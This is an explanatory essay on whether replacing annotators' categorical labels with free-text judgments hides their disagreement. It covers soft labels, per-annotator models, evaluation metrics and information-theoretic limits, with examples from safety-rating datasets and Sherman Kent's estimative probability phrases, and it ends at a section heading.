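# Does replacing labels with free-text judgments hide disagreement between annotators?

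## Why annotators disagree, and what labels and free text are

AI developers rely on people, called annotators, to judge examples, such as whether a comment is toxic, whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers use these judgments to train and test their systems. Annotators often disagree. Traditionally, they pick an answer from a fixed list. Developers now also collect text from them, such as typed answers, reasons, criticisms and general rules, and in some projects only the text goes on to the next stage. This change could make disagreement easier or harder to see.

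### One reply, ten annotators

*DICES Dataset* (2023) collects conversations between people and a chatbot, along with safety ratings of them. In one part of the collection, 123 people rated each of 350 conversations. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behavior, reproduces an exchange from another part. After the user confirms being fine, the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters chose Yes, No or Unsure to indicate whether this reply was unsafe for any reason.

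Ten annotators judge the reply (their votes and comments here are invented). Seven choose No, two choose Yes and one chooses Unsure. Each choice is a categorical label, meaning a judgment from a fixed list of options. Most projects want one answer per item, so they aggregate the judgments, or combine them into a single target, usually by majority vote. Here the result is No. Researchers call this the "gold" label and mark a model right or wrong by it. The gold label doesn't show that three annotators answered differently.

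Now the same ten people type their judgments instead of choosing a label. Of the seven who chose No, one finds the chatbot considerate and another finds it cold but hardly dangerous. One who chose Yes worries that a lonely user might take the line as a rejection. The person who chose Unsure wants to know what happened earlier in the conversation. Someone else writes only "a bit off". These comments show that the No votes covered more than one opinion and that the unsure annotator lacked information. But "a bit off" could come from someone who chose Yes or someone who chose No, and taking a majority vote would require first deciding which comments mean the same thing.

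### The single right answer and its critics

In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) write that researchers usually create a gold standard by designing an annotation scheme to get the highest agreement they can, then reconciling the remaining differences by hand or merging them statistically. Researchers also use agreement to measure quality, mostly because it is easy to calculate. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects. Three of them believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but they still needed a single gold label for each item for the next step of their work.

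Aroyo and Welty (2015) criticized this practice in *Truth Is a Lie*. They list seven "myths" of annotation, among them that every example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, and that one annotator per example is enough. Much of their evidence comes from medical sentences in which annotators had to name the relation between two terms. One sentence calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and every annotator chose "treats". Another describes how people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply during World War II, and annotators split between "treats" and "prevents". A careful reader can infer that antibiotics help against typhus, since otherwise the shortage would not matter, but the sentence never states it. The split therefore carries information about the sentence that a gold label would discard.

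To preserve disagreement between annotators, Aroyo and Welty record each annotator's choices as a row of zeros and ones, with one position for every possible relation, and add the rows together. The total has one high count when the sentence is clear and several middling counts when it is vague. In their experiments, the pattern of counts became stable at about 15 annotators per sentence. By their account, standard practice at the time was to show more than 90 percent of examples to only one annotator each.

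They also hold that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative", but their practical proposal requires only that some sentences support two readings. They do not accept every dissenting answer. They count annotators as low quality if they regularly depart from the crowd and rarely agree with any other annotator. That rule flags people who click at random, but it would also flag a careful person with a rare point of view, which is why it matters where a disagreement comes from.

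### Where disagreement comes from

Some disagreement is error, because annotators get tired, skim, or forget an instruction. Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) found that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks, as cited in *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement. That inconsistency may not all be carelessness, since people also change their minds.

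Annotators sometimes disagree because the item lacks the information they need to judge it. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, give the example of a post whose author promises to take a "bitch" out, which may be a threat against a woman or may be about a dog. In other cases the item is clear enough but the instructions are incomplete. If annotators must mark "Berlin" in "Berlin decided" as a place or an organization, and the guidelines don't cover cities that stand for governments, each annotator has to guess.

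Annotators also disagree because their values and experience differ. Khurana and colleagues point out that nobody misunderstands "I hate boomers". People disagree about whether a generation can be the target of hate speech, and more context would not resolve this. Background explains some of these differences. Xu and Jurgens report that moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture did, and that demographic traits do not consistently explain how people annotate on less socially charged tasks. An annotator's group therefore does not reliably predict their view.

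Terms for the causes of disagreement vary. Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" only for unclear instructions and "impossibility" for items with too little information. They separate the causes because each needs a different fix: retraining for error, better instructions for ambiguity, and more context for impossibility. Misdiagnosing the cause can also harm annotators. Zhang and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators.

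*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) puts the main distinction into a formula:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the answer that the population as a whole would give on item $j$, $\delta_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s deviation from it, and $\mu_{ij}$ is the answer that annotator believes to be correct. The recorded label reflects $\mu_{ij}$ plus noise from slips and inattention. With one label per person, a researcher cannot easily tell how much of a disagreement comes from conviction and how much from noise. Asking the same person again later helps, because people should usually repeat an answer they believe and should not usually repeat a slip. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing.

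A few studies have tried to sort real disagreements by cause. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had annotators review their answers about toxic implications in Reddit comments while seeing the other annotators' choices. The annotators had originally given identical answers on 34 to 82 percent of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their errors and accepted some differing answers as equally correct, agreement was at least 72 percent on every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to different but defensible interpretations. The study covered 47 English comments, and the annotators already agreed on the opening questions for all of them, such as whether the comment was toxic. The annotators also classified their own disagreements. The proportions may be quite different elsewhere.

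*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tests the role of error in another way, using a dataset in which annotators labeled posts and highlighted the words that justified their label. The overlap between two annotators is the number of words both highlighted divided by the number either highlighted. It averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label, so people who disagreed had mostly looked at the same evidence. This counts against careless reading as the main cause of disagreement, but it does not separate a difference in values from a difference over what the word "hateful" covers.

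### Variation is wider than disagreement

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposes the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels, as distinct from errors. She prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold, and often they can. One comment in the Reddit data connects the 2023 earthquake in Turkey with the country's turn away from secularism. One annotator took its main implication to be that Muslim Turks had been harmed, and another took it to be that President Erdoğan had behaved badly. The comment supports both readings, and Schouten and colleagues classify the difference as one in name only. The two people who differ over "I hate boomers" do contradict each other. Plank's term covers their case too, since it includes genuine disagreement, but not all variation is disagreement. In practice,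 the two cases look the same in a table of labels, because each appears as two people making different choices.

### One standard or many views

The amount of disagreement also depends on what the instructions ask for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of setting up a task. Under the descriptive paradigm, annotators give their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. A researcher who studies beliefs about hate speech needs this kind of data. Under the prescriptive paradigm, annotators apply one standard from the guidelines, whether or not they agree with it. A social media company needs data of this kind to enforce its content policy.

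To show the contrast, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table gives average agreement and Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement).

| Group | Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.90% | 0.20 |
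| Prescriptive | Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | The prescriptive question, with a short definition only | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The control group's question sounded impersonal, but its members disagreed about as much as the people who gave their personal feelings. Annotators applied a shared standard only when they had detailed guidelines.

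High agreement of this kind shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but not whether they think the rule is right. Aroyo and Welty object to detailed guidelines because they lead annotators to make choices they may not believe in. They cite a rule under which a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in Washington counts as placing her in Washington. Röttger and colleagues accept losing annotators' own views where someone has a legitimate need for one consistent policy, and add that written guidelines at least let others read and contest the chosen belief. The disagreement then moves to the people who write the guidelines. In descriptive data, however, a sincere minority view is hard to tell from a slip, because no right answer is specified. Röttger and colleagues advise against collecting labels without choosing between the two approaches, since the resulting labels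 represent neither a range of beliefs nor any one of them.

### The kinds of free text

A free-text judgment can replace the label. For example, an annotator might type "a bit off" instead of choosing Yes or No, and someone else must then interpret that answer before anyone can count it.

An explanation accompanies a label and is meant to give the annotator's reasons. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) notes that in e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, different people wrote the explanations after the labels had been chosen. Such an explanation can justify the label but may not give the original annotator's reason. In newer datasets, the same person supplies both. Community Alignment, the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has more than 233,000 comparisons of chatbot answers by 3,603 people in five countries, with written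 reasons for 44 percent of the comparisons. At least ten people judged each prompt in a subset of 2,582.

A critique points out faults in a particular output, such as a wrong step in a calculation or a missing warning in medical advice. A person or another model may write it.

Principles and rubrics are more general. A principle is a rule for many situations, and a rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank chatbot answers and rate criteria from −10 to 10. Participants could also write their own criteria. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method that condenses many people's preferences, and their reasons for them, into a short list of principles for a model to follow. A principle on that list may represent many people even though none of them wrote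 it.

### Where the judgments go

Developers use many of these judgments to train chatbots. Typically, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to give preferred answers higher scores, and further training then pushes the chatbot toward answers that score well. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, so annotators with opposite preferences push that score in opposite directions.

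Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate unaided, such as checking a very long program. In one method, a human judge reads a model's written critique before deciding, so the critique can influence the judgment.

Text can hide, reveal or settle a disagreement. It hides one when people who judge differently write similar words, or when a summary of their comments leaves the difference out. It reveals one when the comments show a conflict or a difference in reasons that the labels did not. It settles one when people change their judgments after writing or reading reasons, or when a written rule decides the matter for everyone. A fair comparison must also consider what labels leave out. In the chatbot example, a majority label hides three answers out of ten, while a soft label, which records the shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent, preserves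 the split but none of the reasons.

The argument for free text is that people can choose the same option, or neighboring ones, for reasons that no list of options anticipates. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of a job vacancy and a beauty advertisement and to explain how their own background shaped their ratings. The advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One woman wrote that the line made her feel good, because she was unhappy with her skin. Another took it to mean that she was not pretty enough for society. Ratings alone would not have shown how each woman read the line. Writing also made some participants reconsider. One who had rated the job vacancy "very fair" noticed afterward that its demand for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who are perfectly fluent.

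The worry is that free text often leaves the judgment unstated. In the same study, a participant highlighted a word in the advertisement and wrote only "The use of the word exclusive", and Arzberger and colleagues could not tell whether she approved. Another participant, commenting on the job vacancy, explained in an interview that she had left out her approval because it seemed obvious. Many people write nothing. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety ratings for AI-generated images, 213 annotators, a third of the total, left no comments, while 90 left more than 20 each, so the comments overrepresent those who like to write. Merging the text can lose more information. Hitzig and colleagues shortened each rubric to at most four highly rated criteria that do not conflict, and they acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

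## Label distributions and models of individual annotators

Majority voting discards more information than other ways of using categorical labels. Researchers can instead train a model on the share of annotators who chose each option, or train it to predict each annotator's answer separately. These methods are a stronger baseline for judging free text because they preserve disagreement that a majority vote hides.

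### Training on shares of votes

Suppose ten annotators judge whether a chatbot's reply is unsafe. Six choose No, three choose Yes and one chooses Unsure. With the options in that order, the majority label is the training target (1, 0, 0), which researchers call a hard target. The soft label is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the share of annotators who chose each option.

The entropy of the soft label measures how divided the annotators were. If $p_k$ is the share who chose option $k$, then

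$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, and an even three-way split has 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options. The hard target also has an entropy of 0, the same as if all ten annotators had chosen No.

During training, the model gives each option a probability $q_k$, and a loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the target. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

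$$L(p, q) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 q_k$$

With the hard label, the loss contains only the term for No, so it keeps falling as the model's probability of No approaches 1. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the annotators' shares. The table shows the loss, in bits, for two predictions.

| Predicted probabilities (No, Yes, Unsure) | Loss with hard target | Loss with soft label |
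|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 | 2.68 |

Training on the hard target therefore favors the model that is almost certain of No, while training on the soft label favors the one that matches the vote.

The soft label is only an estimate. If 60 percent of a large population would choose No, the share among ten people drawn at random has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Many datasets have only three to five annotators per item, which makes the estimate even less precise.

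### Scoring a predicted distribution

Cross-entropy is an awkward way to score the model's predictions on new items. A perfect prediction of the 6-3-1 vote scores 1.30, while a perfect prediction of a unanimous vote scores 0. The score also becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an option that somebody chose.

The Manhattan distance is simpler. It adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, $\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$, and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap. If a model predicts No with certainty for the 6-3-1 vote, the distance is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8.

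The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$JSD(p, q) = H(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q)$$

For the same prediction it is about 0.24 bits, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, a study of sexism in Arabic YouTube comments, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) prefer the Manhattan distance because it is easier to interpret. With only two options, this distance is twice the error in the predicted share of either one.

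Neither measure accounts for the order of the options. If everyone rates a sentence 1 on a six-point scale of sarcasm, predictions of 2 and 6 both get the worst possible Manhattan score. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far votes would have to move along the scale, is 1 for the first prediction and 5 for the second.

### Whether the spread is real

A soft label is worth learning only if other annotators would disagree in a similar way. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of sentences. They showed each pair to 50 annotators, who used a slider running from −50 to 50 to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. They then removed 14 annotators whose ratings correlated poorly with the others' and 37 who had given too few usable ratings. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39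 ratings each.

For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which represents one true answer with noise around it and could be wide enough to fit a difficult pair. The other could use several bell curves, which would suit a pair on which people fell into separate camps. On most pairs, the two models predicted the ten ratings about equally well. Where they differed, the model with several curves usually did better, so the camps had reappeared among people whose ratings had not been used to fit it. The researchers also found that disagreement persisted when they varied the amount of context.

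This is good evidence that random noise does not fully explain the disagreement. It is weaker evidence against a shared misunderstanding, since annotators who misread the instructions in the same way would also form a stable group.

One objection to soft labels is that they turn mistakes into training data. The single Unsure vote in the example may be a mistake, but the soft label still gives it a tenth of the weight. Researchers who use soft labels can still check annotators for error without assuming that everyone in the minority is wrong.

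Bazaid and Zubiaga's dataset contains 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, the same three native speakers labeled every comment as sexist or not. Bazaid and Zubiaga hid 450 test comments among the others, with correct labels that followed clearly from the guidelines, and every annotator got at least 95.3 percent of these right. Annotators also saw 96 comments again in later sessions and repeated their earlier label 93.4 percent of the time on average.

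If every changed answer came from a random slip, each label would have about a 3.4 percent chance of error. Slips at that rate would split three otherwise unanimous annotators on about 10 percent of comments, but the annotators split on 34.1 percent. This rough calculation suggests that carelessness explains only a minority of these splits. It does not show that each split was reasonable, because slips may cluster on difficult comments and the hidden checks were all clear cases.

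Another approach is to ask annotators to review the labels. For VariErr, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, four people labeled 500 items and explained their labels, then judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. If annotators later reject a label they gave themselves, it is probably a mistake.

### Predicting each annotator

A soft label treats annotators as interchangeable, although the same person may dissent in the same way on many items. Majority labels can also be inconsistent with one another. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, describe two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different annotators. Most of one group find the phrase offensive and most of the other do not, so the sentences receive opposite labels. A model is then trained on contradictory labels, even if every annotator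 was consistent.

Their solution is to predict each annotator's label separately. An encoder, the part of a language model that turns text into numbers, represents each post as a list of 768 values. Each annotator has a small output layer that uses these values to predict how that person would label the post. For a post $i$ with encoded text $h_i$, the training loss adds up the errors for the annotators $A_i$ who actually labeled it:

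$$L_i = \sum_{j \in A_i} L\big(y_{ij}, f_j(h_i)\big)$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s label and $f_j$ is that annotator's output layer. All the annotators' labels help to train the encoder, so predictions for someone who labeled few posts benefit from the others' labels. Researchers call such models perspectivist, after the view that data and models should keep people's differing judgments.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested the design on 27,665 social media posts, which 18 annotators had labeled for hate speech, about three per post. They took a majority vote of the 18 predictions and compared it with the actual majority label. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of hateful posts that a model flags with the share of flagged posts that are hateful (100 is perfect).

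| Model | F1 against the majority label | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.32 | 20.5 minutes |
| Shared encoder, one output per annotator | 59.49 | 22.3 minutes |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.54 | 158.4 minutes |

Keeping the individual votes thus improved predictions of the majority vote, with little extra computation. The real annotators also tended to disagree on posts where the 18 predictions diverged, and this divergence tracked their disagreement better than the standard model's confidence did.

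The method needs enough labels from each person. On a set of Reddit posts with 82 annotators, it beat the standard model on only two of six emotions. Some annotators had never marked a given emotion as present in the training data, so their output layers had no positive examples. After Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels each, the method beat the standard model on four of the six emotions, though by small margins.

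Grouping annotators who tend to agree gives each model more labels to learn from than any one annotator provides. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), models of such groups outperformed both majority-vote models and models of individuals on several datasets. Modeling groups also required training fewer models than modeling each individual. The groups are based on people's answers rather than their age or nationality, which helps when background predicts judgments poorly. However, group models still hide any disagreement within a group.

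Chou (2024), in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, likewise found that modeling individual raters improved predictions of the majority label for emotions in recorded speech. Chou also objects to testing only on recordings with a clear majority, because this leaves out recordings on which raters are divided.

### Releasing individual labels

Researchers can build these models only if the dataset records who gave which label. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels of detail in how datasets report labels. Most datasets give one final label per item. Some give the distribution of votes, others include each person's labels under an anonymous identifier, and a few add information about the annotators' backgrounds.

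To see what the final label leaves out, Prabhakaran and colleagues measured each annotator's agreement with the majority using Cohen's kappa, which compares two sets of labels. For judgments of disgust, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3. In a sentiment dataset, about a third of 1,481 annotators also had very low agreement. White annotators there averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a small but statistically significant gap. Some of the low scores may reflect careless work, but nobody can investigate that from the final labels alone.

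Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that developers release individual labels, document how they recruited annotators, and share the annotators' background information when they can do so responsibly. Sharing it puts the annotators' privacy at risk, particularly in small groups.

### How well the methods work

Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a competition for models that predict how people disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. Teams could predict the distribution of votes, the answers of individual annotators, or both. The table compares the best result on each dataset with a baseline that always gives the most common answer or distribution from the training data. Lower numbers are better. The scales differ, so only the two numbers within a cell are comparable.

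| Task | Annotators | Error on the distribution (best / baseline) | Error on individuals (best / baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.422 / 0.518 | 0.289 / 0.316 |
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.746 / 1.170 | 0.156 / 0.239 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.983 / 3.231 | 0.080 / 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.233 / 0.595 | 0.124 / 0.345 |

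The overall winner, Opt-ICL, used a large language model that its developers had trained on more than 40 other datasets in which annotators often disagreed. For each prediction, they gave the model as many of one annotator's earlier answers as would fit in the prompt and asked how that person would label the new item. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up, which took a similar approach with ten earlier answers per annotator. The third-placed system, twinhter, used a smaller model trained on pairs of a text and an annotator. All three teams first predicted individual annotators' answers, then combined them into a distribution.

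An annotator's past answers helped Opt-ICL more than age, gender or other background information, which made almost no difference. Nationality and ethnicity did help another system, which was built on a smaller model.

The results for individual annotators were modest on irony, where the best system was wrong 28.9 percent of the time and the baseline 31.6 percent. They were far better on the two datasets with four annotators, each of whom had labeled nearly every item. The labels alone may not explain that success, because the leading systems on those datasets also used the annotators' written explanations, which Leonardelli and colleagues credit with improving the predictions. Every annotator in the tests also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether a model can predict a new annotator's labels.

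Bazaid and Zubiaga compared the methods more directly by training the same two encoders on majority labels, soft labels and individual labels. Averaged over the three dialects, F1 scores on the majority label barely differed, ranging from 0.751 to 0.755. The Manhattan distance between the models' predictions and the annotators' votes fell from 0.508 with majority labels to 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with individual labels. The improvement was statistically significant in fewer than half of the comparisons.

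The averages also hid a trade-off. Soft labels usually moved predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on comments that divided them, but further away on unanimous ones. The models had become less certain in general and had not learned which comments were contentious. At best, a model given one divided and one unanimous comment ranked the divided one as more contentious 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and about 59 or 60 percent for a much simpler model based on word counts. Training on disagreement is therefore not yet a reliable way to decide which comments need human review.

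### What a distribution leaves out

A label distribution does not show which annotators a model agrees with. Two annotators called 53 to 54 percent of the Moroccan comments sexist, and the third called 35 percent sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, agreed with the two stricter annotators on 83 to 85 percent of comments and with the more lenient one on 73 percent. Bazaid and Zubiaga could see this only because they had kept each annotator's labels.

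Identical distributions can also have different causes. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) gives an example in which three annotators may each mark more than one emotion in a passage.

| Case | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed emotions | Fear and anticipation | Fear | No emotion |
| Competing readings | Fear | Fear | Anticipation |
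| Missing answer | Fear and anticipation | Fear | Blank |

If the blank counts as a vote against both emotions, fear has two votes out of three in every case and anticipation has one. One person thinks the passage expresses both emotions in the case of mixed emotions, but nobody does in the case of competing readings. If researchers exclude the blank, the shares in the case with the blank become 100 percent for fear and 50 percent for anticipation, so the distribution depends partly on how they treat missing answers.

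Öhman and colleagues found these patterns in real data. Three annotators marked emotions in 1,677 short passages of Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. When one annotator marked fear, a second marked anticipation 1.52 times as often as usual, but each of these two marked both emotions on the same passage less often than chance would predict. They apparently treated fear and anticipation as alternative readings. Anger from one of these annotators also tended to coincide with disgust from the other, but each often marked both, which suggests that the emotions overlap.

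The remaining annotator had labeled only 184 passages. Her agreement with one of the others, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 across the whole book and 0.39 on those passages. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from missing labels, although the other two annotators also agreed with each other more than usual on those 184 passages.

Averaging ratings of intensity loses information in the same way. A middling average can mean that every annotator saw a moderate emotion, or that some saw a strong one and others saw none.

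Individual labels distinguish all of these cases, which makes them the strongest label-based alternative to free text, but they do not show why annotators differ. If one annotator marks anger and disgust and another marks only anger, the second may have rejected disgust or may be less inclined to add a second label. For this reason, Öhman and colleagues describe their patterns as "signatures" and not causes.

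The Hemingway annotators could also type an emotion that was missing from the list. For one passage, an annotator chose anticipation and fear, while another left the main label blank and typed "pessimism". Öhman and colleagues suggest that pessimism may combine anticipation and fear, in which case the annotators largely agreed. Their analysis, like most, used only the listed labels, so the second annotator's main answer appears in it as a blank.

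## When shared wording covers different judgments

Different answers can express the same judgment, as "pessimism" may have done in the Hemingway study. People can also write the same words but hold different judgments. A record hides disagreement if nobody can tell from it how people's judgments differed. Labels can hide disagreement as easily as text can, so the two should be compared by how much each hides.

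### Writing, reading and merging

A disagreement between annotators can be lost at three stages. Annotators with different judgments may write the same text. A reader or scoring program may miss a difference that the text does express, as when a program checks only whether a comment mentions risk and so treats "slightly risky" and "extremely risky" alike. Someone who combines several comments into a summary may also leave the difference out.

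If the annotators' comments show how their judgments differ but a program or summary missed it, a researcher who has kept the comments can reread them with a better program or write a better summary. If the annotators never put the difference into words, someone has to go back and ask them.

Suppose ten annotators consider whether a chatbot's advice will harm someone. Five put the chance at 80 percent and five at 20 percent, and all ten write "could be risky". If a researcher picks one of the ten at random, the judgment $J$ has an entropy of 1 bit, as for a fair coin. The text has an entropy of 0, because it is always the same. The mutual information between judgment and text is the amount by which the text reduces uncertainty about the judgment:

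$$I(J;T) = H(J) - H(J \mid T) = 1 - 1 = 0 \text{ bits}$$

Here $H(J \mid T)$ is the uncertainty about $J$ that remains once the researcher has seen the text. The same ten people could have produced different records.

| Record | Information about the judgment |
|---|---|
| All ten write "could be risky" | 0 bits |
| Yes or No: "Is there any risk of harm?" | 0 bits |
| Four of those at 80 percent write "dangerous", the other six people write "could be risky" | 0.61 bits |
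| Yes or No: "Is harm more likely than not?" | 1 bit |

In the mixed case, a reader can be certain of the judgment behind "dangerous". "Could be risky" leaves some doubt, because one of the six people who wrote it put the chance at 80 percent. A well-chosen label is more informative than the text here, but a badly chosen one is no more informative than the vaguest comment.

A careful reader cannot make up for what the writing lost. The data-processing inequality, which Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, states and proves, gives the limit:

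$$I(J;R) \le I(J;T)$$

If the reader learns about the judgment only through the text, the reader's interpretation adds no information about the judgment for someone who already has the text, so $H(J \mid T) = H(J \mid T, R)$. Taking the text away cannot reduce the uncertainty, so $H(J \mid T, R) \le H(J \mid R)$. The interpretation therefore leaves at least as much uncertainty about the judgment as the text does.

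The two sides are equal when the interpretation keeps everything in the text that bears on the judgment. Merging can be harmless for the same reason. For example, the number of heads is as useful as the full sequence of tosses for estimating a coin's bias. Similarly, a summary of how many annotators held each view preserves the split, but not who held which view.

The inequality holds for any reader, including a very capable AI model, but only if the reader has no other information about that annotator's judgment. A reader who also sees the annotator's label or earlier answers, or who can ask a follow-up question, may recover what the text left out. Arzberger and colleagues recovered an unwritten approval through an interview.

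Mutual information does not measure how much a difference matters. If the two groups had put the chance of harm at 51 and 49 percent, the judgments would still carry 1 bit. Researchers must first decide which differences to preserve. They also cannot observe a judgment directly, so they compare the text with something more precise, such as a number from the same person.

### "A serious possibility"

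In March 1951, American intelligence officials issued an estimate of the chance that Yugoslavia would be invaded that year. Citing military preparations in the Soviet satellite states, they wrote that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent belonged to the Board of National Estimates, which had overseen the text, and he describes what happened next in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*.

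A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. Kent's answer jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording. Their answers all differed somewhat, with the lowest at about 20 to 80 and the highest at 80 to 20.

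About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, the twenty-ninth estimate in a series, and a committee of the intelligence agencies had reviewed and approved it, apparently without anyone noticing the problem. Kent was more troubled that the Board's members had failed to communicate with one another than that they had failed to communicate with their readers. He wondered whether they had spent five months agreeing on wording while still holding different judgments.

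When the Board merged its members' judgments into one phrase, it lost the differences between them. The Policy Planning Staff then took the phrase to mean lower odds than Kent had intended. A vote on whether an attack was more likely than not would have divided the Board and exposed the disagreement. However, Kent was recalling these events more than a decade later, and some members may have settled on a number only when he asked for one.

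Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to prevent this by giving phrases fixed meanings. They first listed 11 phrases and assigned odds to them, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They then started from the numbers instead and kept five levels between certainty and impossibility.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
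| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

They reserved "possible" for events that analysts could not put odds on, and they ruled out modifiers such as "serious".

Some colleagues, whom Kent calls the "poets", objected that artificial definitions give language a false precision. They wanted to keep phrases such as "may well", which hint at odds when the evidence would not support "probably". Kent thought such phrases were a way to avoid committing to a judgment. But he conceded that many readers would miss the intended meaning no matter how carefully the writer chose the words. Specialists who had their own definitions also disagreed with one another. Kent found that analysts of aerial photographs used "probable" roughly where he would have written "almost certain".

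### How readers interpret the same phrase

Later experiments measured how far readers differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "likely" as a probability above 66 percent and "very likely" as one above 90 percent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the report's authors had intended and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

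A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. Each person's estimates for a phrase were stable from one sentence to another, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The estimates differed widely between people, and neither age, sex nor overall attitude to climate change accounted for the differences. Volunteers apparently had their own fairly settled meanings for the same words.

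In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues found that members of the public in 24 countries, using 17 languages, tended to read strong probability phrases as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended.

Budescu and colleagues call the result an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone understands a phrase as they do. They note that vague phrases help the IPCC's authors bridge their disagreements, but suspect that readers' interpretations often vary more than the authors' views did. A shared phrase can therefore hide disagreement among its writers while also causing new misunderstandings for readers.

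### How far fixed meanings help

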